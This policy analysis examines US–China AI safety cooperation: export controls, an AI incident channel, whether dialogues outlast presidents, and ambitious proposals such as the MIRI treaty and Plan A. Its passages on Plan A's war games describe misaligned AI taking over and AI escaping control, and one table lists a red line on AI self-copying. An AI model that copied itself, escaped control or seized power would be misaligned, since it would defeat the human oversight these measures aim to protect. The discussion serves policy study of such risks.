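The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is headquartered in the United States. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule formally withdrew Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had never enforced, including its control on exporting the weights of advanced models.

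The US government can still restrict individual models. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocks sensitive questions about hacking and biology. Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to both models, and the company withdrew Fable for all users. By mid-July, the government had lifted the controls on Fable but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users, according to MacCarthy and Schonander.

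American companies also accuse Chinese ones of copying their models by distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Outsiders can't check those figures because Anthropic holds the account records. Developers also commonly distill their own models, so the accusation is more about lack of permission than about the technique.

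Beijing retaliates mainly by restricting mineral exports. In December 2024, it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, which go into chips and weapons. It imposed export controls on seven rare earths in April 2025 and broadened them that October. It suspended many of these measures after Trump and Xi reached a trade deal in South Korea. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that Beijing has extended the suspension of the 2024 ban until 27 January 2027. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that China's general licensing rules and its ban on exports for American military use remain in force.

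### How chip controls get in the way of safety talks

Chinese officials who hear Americans describe a safety risk may suspect that an export control will follow. The administration's vocabulary encourages this suspicion. BIS (2026) announced that the November rule covers remote access to "American Super Intelligence Technology", the term the White House also uses for its dialogue with China on shared risks. CAISI, the obvious agency for exchanging testing methods with Chinese experts, is in the same department as BIS.

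Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and said the chip export rule went against what the two sides had agreed. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University called American policy "technological containment". He was talking about chips and did not mention safety talks, but officials who share his view will look for a hidden purpose in any threshold Washington proposes for testing Chinese models.

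Controls also give both sides something to bargain over. China could ask for better chips, or for access to Mythos, before agreeing to delay the release of a dangerous open-weight model. Washington could offer chips in return for the same delay. A safety measure that both governments want would then have to wait until they agreed on terms. Bargaining can also make a measure temporary. Beijing renews the minerals suspension for short periods alongside the trade truce, and an incident channel in the same bargain would have an expiry date too.

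The AI talks and the chip dispute also occupy the same officials. Bessent led the American side in the September AI talks and described the incident channel in his speech of 10 November. Six days later, BIS released a rule that it said was written "by and at the direction of" his department and the National Security Council. Bessent then sat beside Trump in Shenzhen with Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Bessent's and Rubio's agencies had both helped draft the latest curbs, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

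China has a similar problem, because He Lifeng's team handles both trade and AI. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said Xi's officials would need to "negotiate night and day" to prevent further export controls. That leaves little time to agree on what counts as an AI incident.

### Which measures depend on restricted technology?

| Measure | What it needs | What a new control could do to it |
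|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launches | nothing from the other side | nothing |
| Incident notices | short messages | nothing in law, though Beijing might stop replying in protest |
| Exchange of testing methods | documents and meetings | little for published methods; some hacking-test software might need a licence |
| Repair of open-source software | public code, and each side's own models | almost nothing |
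| Red line on self-copying | an agreed definition and test | little, if the test uses an open-weight model |
| Joint study of open-weight models | a download and a modest number of chips | little, unless the project rents many American chips |
| Shared tests on closed American models | access to the model | end them within days |
| Joint computing platform | advanced chips, probably in a third country | require licences or make the platform illegal |
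| Limits on training | chip counts and inspections | give China a reason to hide chips |

The measures in the bottom three rows are the most exposed. The Fable order shows how quickly a government can end access to a closed model. If Chinese testers had been studying Fable on 12 June, they would have lost access along with everyone else.

The distillation charges make such tests harder to arrange even when no order applies. A Chinese group that wanted to measure an American model's hacking ability would send it thousands of difficult tasks and save every answer. This would look to the company's security staff much like an attempt to copy the model. The company could supervise the test and keep the full answers to itself, but the Chinese group would then have to trust the company's account of what the model did.

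A joint computing platform could fall under several parts of the November rule at once. If the two governments put 300 H100 chips in Singapore to test verification methods, they would be using less than half the threshold for remote access. But sending the chips there would need a licence unless the customer was an American company, and the data centre might already rent chips to other Chinese companies, which could take the total over the threshold. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a licence is also needed when remote access is used to train models for Chinese entities. A site in Switzerland would avoid the Singapore licence but not the other two problems.

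BIS could exempt computing for joint safety research that both governments approve. The rule already exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products and videos, if the operator files with BIS. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so supporters of joint research could ask for a similar exemption. Someone would then have to check that the chips were used for nothing else, and the tools for checking this are at an early stage.

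Limits on training would suffer most because they require a count of China's chips. Washington could also use that count to find smuggled chips, so each new export control gives Beijing another reason to refuse it.

### What happened when controls tightened?

| Tightening | AI cooperation afterwards |
|---|---|
| December 2024: controls on China's ability to make advanced chips | the Lima nuclear statement, 16 days old, stood; the two governments renewed their science agreement but left out critical technologies |
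| January 2025: stricter checks for chip factories | no official AI talks that year |
| June 2026: a move against chip "loopholes", then the Fable and Mythos order | AI talks in New York in September, and agreement on an incident channel |
| 16 November 2026: controls on remote access and on chips for five more countries | Trump and Xi met three days later and discussed AI |

None of these controls ended an AI dialogue, but there was no dialogue to end in 2024 and 2025, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. The Geneva talks had already lapsed after one round, and a new president and a tariff war explain the lack of talks in 2025 at least as well as chip rules do. The two useful tests come from 2026, when both leaders wanted to protect a trade truce.

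In June, China's Commerce Ministry called the American move against loopholes an abuse of export controls and urged Washington to correct it, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). Three and a half months later, China's trade negotiators were discussing AI in New York. The order on Anthropic's models did not stop the talks either, though it bore more directly on their subject.

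November was a harder test. BIS released its rule the day Trump left for Asia, and the rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and said the curbs departed from the leaders' consensus, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Yet the Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI and, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, did not mention chips. Five days later, Beijing extended its suspension of the minerals ban.

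Beijing had other reasons to hold back. Garcia Herrero thinks it sees Trump as its best protection against officials who want tougher controls. The extension also came hours after Trump helped Jensen Huang, a critic of strict chip controls, return as head of Nvidia, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). The extension lasts only two months. The controls may also have prevented the separate AI session that both governments had promised for November. There is no public record of that session, but no public evidence connects its absence to the chip rule.

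The dialogue may have survived only because Beijing would gain little by cancelling it. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, so an export ban hurts American industry, whereas cancelling a few meetings about AI incidents would hurt almost nobody. If the dialogue became important to Washington, Beijing would have more to gain by cancelling it.

These events show only whether the measures in the top half of the sorting survive. No one has tried a joint computing platform or a limit on training, so there is no direct evidence of whether either would survive export controls. The closest evidence is the science agreement, which the two governments kept in December 2024 by removing the disputed technologies from it.

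### Should chips be on the agenda?

MacCarthy and Schonander want export controls kept out of the talks. They argue that China should not use the talks to get chips and that Washington should not use them to hold back Chinese models. They quote McGuire, who wants much tougher controls but says that these would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety". Sheehan's parallel action would also keep export controls separate, because each government would act for its own reasons and not in exchange for concessions.

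McGuire only partly separates safety dialogue from export controls, because his longer-term plan relies on the controls to push Beijing to limit its models. Chinese officials would see the plan as an attempt to contain China that includes a safety dialogue.

Chinese officials and scholars tend to treat access and safety as one subject, as the Chinese delegation did in Geneva and Li Yan's essay does. Cai Cuihong's objection to restricting cloud services in the name of security applies directly to the November rule. China has been more flexible in practice than in its statements. Beijing has not publicly made chips a condition of the incident channel, which it agreed to three months after the Fable order.

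On the American side, Trump is the most willing to trade. In July 2025, his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that renewed sales of an earlier Nvidia chip, the H20, were part of a deal over rare earth magnets. In November 2026, Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed some chip restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). He also told Fox News that the United States could sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. None of these commercial trades or favours involved a safety measure in return.

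The case for linking risk measures to chip exports is that some measures would burden China more than the United States. Chinese companies rely on open-weight models to win users abroad, so a delay before each release would hurt them, and Beijing could reasonably ask for something in return. But chips are a poor thing to offer, because China is hardly buying the ones it can already get and Washington can't promise a continued supply of better ones.

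American chip policy changes too fast for the US to trade chips for safety commitments. Rush Doshi, who directed China policy on Biden's National Security Council, said the scandal around Huang drove the November rule, and Chen also blamed domestic politics and rivalry between departments. The House has passed its own bill on remote access, and senators want the power to review chip licences. A Chinese negotiator who accepted such a trade could lose the chips over a matter unrelated to AI safety.

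Keeping chips out of the talks is therefore the better choice, but the two governments need to prepare for the next dispute. They could state in writing that the incident channel stays open whatever happens over trade. This would not bind Beijing, but it would make it harder for Beijing to justify not responding. Three deadlines will soon test the arrangement. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, the minerals suspension expires on 27 January, and the licensing deadline for overseas data centres falls around 17 February. A working AI session at the end of February would be better evidence that the arrangement can survive trade disputes than the friendly tone in Shenzhen.

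## Do such understandings outlast a change of US president?

Most official US–China dialogues have not outlasted the president who launched them. The arrangements that did were mostly small and routine, and the people who ran them kept their jobs after the election. The 2026 AI dialogue, by contrast, still depends on Trump, Xi and Bessent. Trump leaves office on 20 January 2029, so the two governments have about two years to give the dialogue an office, a written basis and a meeting schedule.

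### From Paulson's dialogue to the trade war

George W. Bush and Hu Jintao started the Strategic Economic Dialogue in 2006, and Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson led the American side. Barack Obama kept it in 2009 but merged it with a separate State Department dialogue. The combined Strategic and Economic Dialogue met every year until June 2016. Donald Trump replaced it in April 2017 with four new dialogues, on diplomacy and security, the economy, law enforcement and cybersecurity, and society and culture.

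The law enforcement dialogue replaced the ministerial talks on cybercrime that Obama and Xi had set up alongside their 2015 agreement on commercial hacking. It met once, in October 2017. The economic and cultural dialogues also met once, and the diplomatic one met twice. All four had lapsed by the time Joe Biden took office in 2021, and the trade war had damaged them more than the change of president did.

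Good design may not be enough to keep a US–China dialogue going. The Joint Commission on Commerce and Trade began in 1983, survived four changes of president, and had working groups through which American companies raised complaints. It last met in November 2016. Trump's trade officials let it lapse because they believed that years of such talks had produced Chinese promises without results.

### The Geneva talks of May 2024

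Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to bring their experts together, and officials took six months to arrange a meeting. An American official said beforehand that the two sides would exchange views on technical risks rather than aim for deliverables, and that the results would shape later rounds, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*.

Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the Americans. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese, according to the readout translated by Geopolitechs.

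Four people who attended the meeting told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Center gave a similar account in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026). He found the Chinese officials professional and courteous, but thought they had chosen to seek geopolitical advantage.

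Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap". Chinese officials had some reason to be suspicious, since Washington was asking them to discuss shared dangers while tightening its limits on chips. The day after the talks, Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) blamed American "hegemony" for undermining cooperation.

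MacCarthy and Schonander, like Singer (2026) in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, attribute the failure to a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign-policy officials. The official list of delegations suggests the divide was less clear. China also sent people from its science and industry ministries, its planning commission and the CAC, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). The American delegation was led by policy officials, not engineers.

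The more important difference was probably who was in charge and what they had come for. Yang's department manages relations with the United States, and Beijing's main complaint about those relations was export controls. His instructions would still have constrained better-matched experts.

### A second round "at an appropriate time"

Sullivan and Foreign Minister Wang Yi met near Beijing in August 2024 and agreed to hold a second round "at an appropriate time", according to Pekingnology's *Readouts of Wang Yi*. They set no date, and the round never took place.

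The Geneva talks may still have helped a little. A week after them, RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) suggested that the next round focus on human control over nuclear weapons, which became the subject of the Lima statement that November. Sullivan then advised Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but found them not particularly interested. The State Department envoy's position also disappeared in the transition, according to the Asia Society. The dialogue had already been idle for eight months when the handover ended it.

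Alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model restarted the talks in 2026. According to Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, Bessent and his Treasury team took on AI because they were already preparing Trump's May visit to Beijing. Even in September it was unclear whether the talks would happen, and the Center for American Progress mentioned a report denying that they would. They went ahead in New York, 28 months after the Geneva talks.

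The Lima statement survived the same handover because nobody had to send an invitation or renew a budget to keep it in place. Trump has not withdrawn the promise, but he hasn't repeated it in its original words either, so it is hard to tell whether his administration is honouring the statement or has just left it alone.

### What the survivors have in common

Three arrangements are still running. The science and technology agreement dates from 1979. The two militaries have kept the MMCA since 1998, even though China suspended meetings under it. The unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University has continued since 2019, according to *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026).

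| Arrangement | Working-level owner | Legal or budgetary base | Fixed dates | Low publicity | Regular users | Changes of president survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce and trade commission, 1983–2016 | Yes | Weak | Mostly | No | Yes | 4 |
| Strategic and economic dialogues, 2006–2016 | Partly | No | Yes | No | Partly | 1, after a redesign |
| Law enforcement and cyber dialogue, 2017 | No | No | No | No | Partly | 0 |
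| Geneva AI talks, 2024 | No | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| MMCA, from 1998 | Yes | Signed agreement | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Science agreement, from 1979 | Yes | Signed agreement, agency budgets | Renewal dates | Yes | Yes | 8 |
| Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, from 2019 | Yes | Private money | Regular rounds | Mostly | Yes | 2 |

The entries are judgements. Seven cases are too few to show which feature matters most, especially since the three that survived have nearly every feature. One of those three isn't a government arrangement. The strategic and economic dialogues do show that fixed dates are not enough to make an arrangement last, since they were held on schedule for a decade and still ended.

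The features may also be a result of the arrangements' modesty. Modest arrangements rarely attract opposition, so perhaps the MMCA and the science agreement lasted because no president cared enough to end them. An AI dialogue that affected which models companies could release would attract much more opposition, however well officials designed it.

The most convincing explanation for the value of a written agreement is that ending it takes a deliberate decision. A president who wants to leave the MMCA has to give notice, and somebody has to defend that choice. A dialogue with no written agreement can end because nobody arranges the next meeting, which is roughly what happened after the Geneva talks.

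A written agreement with an expiry date can also be vulnerable to a change of president. The science agreement's current term ends in August 2029, seven months after the next inauguration, and the agreement will lapse unless both governments renew it. The new administration will have to make that decision while many senior jobs are still empty.

### Is bureaucracy a bigger problem than ill will?

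The Asia Society argues that a leader's endorsement alone "produces a channel rather than a process". To carry out its promises, a government needs people who can test models, review security risks, judge the effects on industry, conduct diplomacy and obtain political approval. In Washington these people work in different agencies, and many of their leaders change every four years. A new president who wants to continue the talks may have to rebuild the team first.

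CAISI's history supports this argument. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute, and Trump's officials renamed it. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) reports that they also narrowed AI safety work to cybersecurity and alignment. But the office continued to test models, while the envoy's position at the State Department disappeared. Werbach also identifies frontier safety as the only area for cooperation with China that remained under both presidents.

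Fragmented agencies do less to explain why talks begin and end. Sullivan's account suggests that the new administration didn't want the dialogue in 2025, and Trump restarted it in 2026 without first fixing the bureaucracy. Center puts more weight on Beijing's intentions. If he is right, a better-organised Washington could not have saved the Geneva talks. The Asia Society itself accepts that mistrust and competition remain fundamental. Its argument is strongest in explaining why the two governments have so far produced little from a dialogue that both presidents support.

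Officials also leave between elections. David Sacks stepped down as the White House's AI czar in March 2026, and CAISI lost its new head a month later.

### Continuity and secrecy in Beijing

Xi has dealt with Obama, Trump, Biden and Trump again. Zhuang Rongwen has run the CAC since 2018, according to the Asia Society. Chinese officials are therefore more likely than their American counterparts to have worked on the previous attempt at an understanding. They can also wait for a president they dislike to leave.

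This continuity is of limited use to Washington because outsiders often can't tell who makes the decisions. The Asia Society points out that the Chinese foreign and commerce ministries can join talks but can't direct the military, the security services or the economic planners. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that when a reporter asked in May who would lead the Chinese side, the Foreign Ministry had "no information available". In the summer there were rumours that it might be Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, who sits above the CAC through a Communist Party commission, but He Lifeng led the Chinese side in New York.

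Chinese officials can also disappear from their posts without explanation, as Foreign Minister Qin Gang did in 2023. The Communist Party usually replaces many senior officials at its congress, and the next one is due in autumn 2027. He Lifeng will be 72 then, past the customary retirement age, though Xi has made exceptions before. Bessent may therefore have a new counterpart more than a year before the next US president takes office.

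### How exposed is the 2026 dialogue?

Bessent's role comes from his interest in AI and from the authority Trump gave him over trade negotiations. The Treasury does not normally play a major role in AI policy, and the Asia Society expects the work to stretch his small staff. The next Treasury secretary has no obligation to take it on. Paulson's dialogue is a mildly encouraging precedent because it was also a Treasury project and Obama kept it, but Obama wanted such a dialogue anyway.

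The dialogue's American name includes Trump's preferred term. A successor could easily rename it, because the Chinese text already calls it the AI dialogue. The greater danger is that the next president sees the dialogue as Trump's project and starts over, as Trump did with Obama's.

The dialogue's main strength is the relationship between Trump and Xi, which will certainly change when a new president takes office. The two leaders met three times in 2026, and each meeting gave officials a deadline. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes both men as relying heavily on personal rapport, with only two years of Trump's presidency left. The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions is the most fragile result because a new administration would inherit no agreed text.

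The Board of Trade, which came out of the same May summit, has made a better start than the AI dialogue. It held its first meeting by video on 13 November and is setting up a working group on agriculture, according to The Straits Times. Farmers and exporters will notice if the board stops meeting, while the AI dialogue has no announced working group and no obvious constituency outside government. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told the Global Times that working teams should now strengthen communication to put the leaders' understandings into practice.

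### What should exist before January 2029

The practical deadline for a new agreement is the summer of 2028, because few US officials will want to sign anything with China during the last months of an election campaign.

| What should exist | By when | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| A named office on each side, with permanent staff | mid-2027 | the loss of the envoy's post after Geneva |
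| A short text in both languages that stays in force until one side gives notice | autumn 2027, before the party congress | a dialogue that ends because nobody acts |
| Money from Congress for the American office | October 2027, when the 2028 budget year begins | dependence on one secretary's staff |
| Two meetings a year, with the spring 2029 date already agreed | the end of 2028 | another "appropriate time" |
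| Regular messages on the incident channel | throughout 2028 | a line that nobody is used to answering |
| A written record of promises and contacts | the November 2028 election | advice that a new team can ignore |

The office is the best place to start, since the other steps need someone to carry them out. Each side could staff it with diplomats working alongside technical experts from CAISI or the CAC, as Elmgren and Koh suggest for the incident channel. Bessent could still lead at summits, and if he left, the people who knew how the channel worked would remain.

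An ordinary agreement between the governments, like the MMCA, would be enough. A treaty would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, which is unlikely. If Congress funded the office, a president would find it harder to close than to drop an envoy's title. But funding would also let hostile members of Congress add conditions, and Congress already restricts two federal agencies' projects with China.

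A narrow agenda would reduce that risk. Center, who served under Biden, told WVIA that a small part of the AI conversation might be separated from the wider competition and limited to specific national security risks. He also wants a way to test and verify any agreement with China. A record of which messages arrived and who replied would be a reasonable start for verifying incident notices and exchanges of testing methods. It would also help the next president's advisers judge whether the dialogue was worth keeping.

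## Which proposals were overrated?

A proposal is overrated if people think it is more feasible or more effective than the record supports. The international agency, the joint laboratory and the chips-for-safety bargain are overrated as measures Washington and Beijing could agree on now. The two most detailed plans, a treaty that halts superintelligence and the scenario called Plan A, describe their own adoption as unlikely, though Plan A's supporters are too hopeful about how soon it could start. Governments can easily agree on modest measures and then overstate their effect.

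### Five ambitious proposals against the five tests

The tests are whether each side would act for its own reasons, whether a measure works without verification, whether it leaks valuable knowledge, whether it survives export controls, and whether it outlasts crises and elections.

| Proposal | What it assumes | Tests it fails | Its supporters' reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection agency like the IAEA | both rivals would admit inspectors | all but the last, perhaps | start with companies, then countries |
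| Joint laboratory like CERN | both would pool their best work | own reasons, leaks, export controls | a shared project removes the reason to race |
| Treaty halting superintelligence | both fear extinction more than losing the lead | all five | it is a goal for when political will exists |
| Plan A | a willing US president and a worried Beijing | all five | options change quickly in a crisis |
| Chips for safety | China wants the chips and Washington can promise them | own reasons, export controls, elections | concessions can be small and reversible |

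### An agency like the IAEA, a laboratory like CERN

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested a similar authority for superintelligence, which could inspect the largest AI projects and restrict their deployment. They thought companies could start by voluntarily adopting some of the rules it might set.

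An AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would exempt the two leading AI developers, the United States and China, from compulsory inspections. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections of all their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, choose which civilian sites to open. Inspections can also miss deliberate cheating. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites while Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme.

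Washington and Beijing are building separate institutions. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). A month earlier, the United States and 34 other countries issued a statement favouring AI-led growth. A shared agency might survive a change of president better than today's dialogue, because it would have a treaty, a budget and permanent staff. But neither government has shown that it wants one with power over its own companies.

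CERN, the European physics laboratory, is an even less apt comparison. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results, whereas both countries want frontier AI for their armed forces and their companies guard their methods. CERN's founders also pooled money for machines that few of them could have built alone, while the United States and China can each pay for frontier AI without the other.

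A shared project would remove the reason to race only if both countries also closed their national projects, and each would want proof that the other had done so. A shared laboratory limited to safety research would avoid that problem, but it would still need advanced chips, which the November 2026 rules make hard to share.

### The treaty of November 2025

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, contains a full draft treaty. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

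The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². A frontier run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would be 500 times the limit. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from early 2025, used about four times the limit. People could keep using existing models.

Under the draft, nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored site. If each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would reach the monitoring threshold in 18 days but take about five years to reach the banned level. The rule would make secret frontier training very slow for anyone who kept to one small cluster. It would do much less to limit research, since scientists can develop many new algorithms on even fewer chips. The draft also bans research towards superintelligence, but enforcement would depend on interviews, whistleblowers and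 intelligence agencies.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that, under their proposal, the United States would give up its technological lead, industry and financial markets would lose money, inspections could expose sensitive information, and the world would miss out on some benefits of AI. They also see some risk that governments would abuse their new powers.

The paper argues that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable, since governments impose strict rules against far smaller dangers, for example in nuclear power. It cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. The survey records opinions about a technology nobody has built, and governments that don't share the estimate have little reason to accept the sacrifices. The paper also rejects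 tight regulation and joint development as substitutes, arguing that neither regulators nor an international body would know how to make superintelligence safe.

Calling the treaty overrated on feasibility would be unfair, because the proposal says it "is not going to be implemented tomorrow" and includes a staged path towards it. The proposal makes a stronger claim about effectiveness, that the draft would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but concedes that new capabilities or training methods could weaken it. Each year of delay therefore makes the draft less reliable, and its thresholds would need to fall.

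### Plan A

Kimmel's example of an unrealistic deal is Plan A, from *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the group. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction.

In the scenario, the two governments agree in 2029 to pause AI development for about six months. They locate nearly all advanced chips, move them to data centres that both sides audit, and make developers publish how they train frontier models. Development then resumes slowly, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Each country regulates its own companies, so there is no global regulator. If the deal fails, each side can disable the other's new data centres, either through kill switches or because they are in third countries. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada.

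The scenario cannot show that Washington would agree, because it assumes that agreement. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains that America makes only good choices in the story while other countries behave as they naturally would. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says that Chinese leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously and probably think time is on their side. He expects them to refuse a deal as long as both are true. Kimmel adds that China may see such a deal as a covert way to contain its rise.

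The terms are also hard to balance. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the deal would attract Beijing by offering access to American algorithms and time to catch up, but those terms would make it unacceptable in Washington. Kokotajlo answers that the United States would lose its lead in algorithms but lock in its lead in computing power, and that negotiators could adjust the concessions. His reply is fair in principle, but he offers no evidence that any mix of concessions would satisfy both governments.

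*AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a LessWrong post, raises a more damaging objection, that Plan A has detailed rules for monitoring chips but no procedure for deciding what the chips may do. If the two countries disagreed about this after signing, each could cripple the other's economy while they argued. Radar can show that a missile is in flight, but experts would probably disagree about whether a rival's AI was about to escape control. A government might also destroy data centres for an unrelated reason, such as believing that its own economy depended on them less. Kokotajlo replied that even a loosely structured deal would be better than the present situation and that he would welcome a better design. Two governments that distrust each other would probably want that design before they signed.

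80,000 Hours reports that Plan A's authors put the odds of something like it happening at 5 to 20%, while Friedman reports individual estimates of 3 to 15%. According to Friedman, they also see about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even with Plan A.

In one of their war games, the US and China limited computing power without opening up the research. Safety work made little progress, a new US administration lifted the limits, and misaligned AI eventually took over. Kokotajlo recalls this kind of ending about twice in roughly ten games that began with a deal. Those games ended better on average than games without a deal, but the organisers had removed the scenario's central difficulty.

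Plan A's supporters are most clearly overoptimistic about the timetable. Astral Codex Ten says the monitoring technology would take one to two years, but Friedman reports that the project's own assessment lists core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. Chips that can count their own operations may not be common until the 2030s, so a deal in 2029 would have to rely heavily on human inspectors.

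Kokotajlo has since changed his mind and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, then invite China to match it, because Beijing would take a request more seriously from a government that had already restricted its own companies. This brings Plan A's first step close to parallel action. He expects China to slow down too, since its progress depends largely on American progress. Scher and colleagues are less hopeful and estimate that a Chinese company might catch up only about six months after an American pause began.

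### Chips for safety

In a chips-for-safety bargain, Washington would relax export controls in return for Chinese commitments on AI. Friedman criticizes Plan A but thinks conditional relief from export controls could be worthwhile. He would start with narrow obligations and concessions that either side could reverse.

Reversible concessions, such as chip sales, could work for a commitment that Washington can observe. If Beijing promised that its companies would wait 30 days before publishing a model's weights, Washington could stop selling chips if a company published sooner. Such concessions would work badly for safety testing, because a company can test carelessly without anyone noticing. Sheehan warns that safety work done as a "half-hearted concession" won't succeed, and says the United States should walk away if Chinese officials want only a trade. The chips would also help China build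 stronger models, which would then need better tests.

The currency is poor too, since neither Chinese demand for the permitted chips nor American supply of better ones is reliable.

### What governments said about slowing down

When calls for a slower pace grew in September 2026, Trump responded that there would be no brakes. His administration had already chosen a voluntary approach. An executive order of 2 June invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release, but expressly rules out mandatory licensing, according to Tanner and colleagues.

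China's public position is warmer in tone but sets no limits either. Xi's call for human control is compatible with developing AI as quickly as possible. Neither government has offered to slow down if the other does, which a treaty or a pause would require at a minimum.

### Modest measures that promise too much

Summit statements are easy to agree on because they require almost nothing of either government. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI and Trump's "joint guardrails" have no joint text, so commanders and engineers have no rules to follow.

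A hotline is overrated if nobody has the training and authority to answer it. Beijing has left older hotlines unanswered in past crises, and the two governments have announced the AI channel but not who will staff it.

Governments can also hold talks mainly so that leaders can announce them. Kimmel lists several reasons either side might want to talk and do nothing: to add a result to an otherwise contentious summit document, to look like a responsible power, or to delay binding rules. The November exchange has no public record, which fits this pattern but doesn't prove it. A better test is whether an agency or a company does anything differently after a meeting, and so far there is no public evidence that the AI dialogue has led to such a change.

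### Are modest measures too small to matter?

Supporters of the ambitious plans can accept all of this and still argue that the modest agenda is more overrated. According to Tanner and colleagues, a United Nations scientific panel reported in July that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. At that rate, agents at the end of 2028 would handle tasks about 11 to 64 times longer than at the start of 2027. Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, before Trump leaves office. If he is right, the two governments could spend the decisive years agreeing on forms for reporting accidents. Sheehan himself concedes that his modest approach may fall short.

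The race may also be less inevitable than officials assume. Li Yan called it a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects that view after illustrating it with a table of scores. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as the best humans at every cognitive task. In the table, each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one country races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0.

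They argue that this omits how racing harms the racer. Rushed development makes a country more likely to lose control of its own AI or provoke a preventive attack, and winning may not bring domination. If these dangers lowered each racer's score by 1.5 points, racing while the rival holds back would score 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. If the rival races, racing would still score 0.5, compared with 0 for holding back. With these illustrative numbers, a government should race only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do so.

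This makes each side's beliefs about the other much more important, which strengthens the case for verification and for the modest exchanges Sheehan wants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against a rival that is certain to race, but they consider such certainty implausible and think cooperation and deterrence can change a rival's choice. Their argument shows what governments should want if they accept these dangers, but not that Trump or Xi accepts them.

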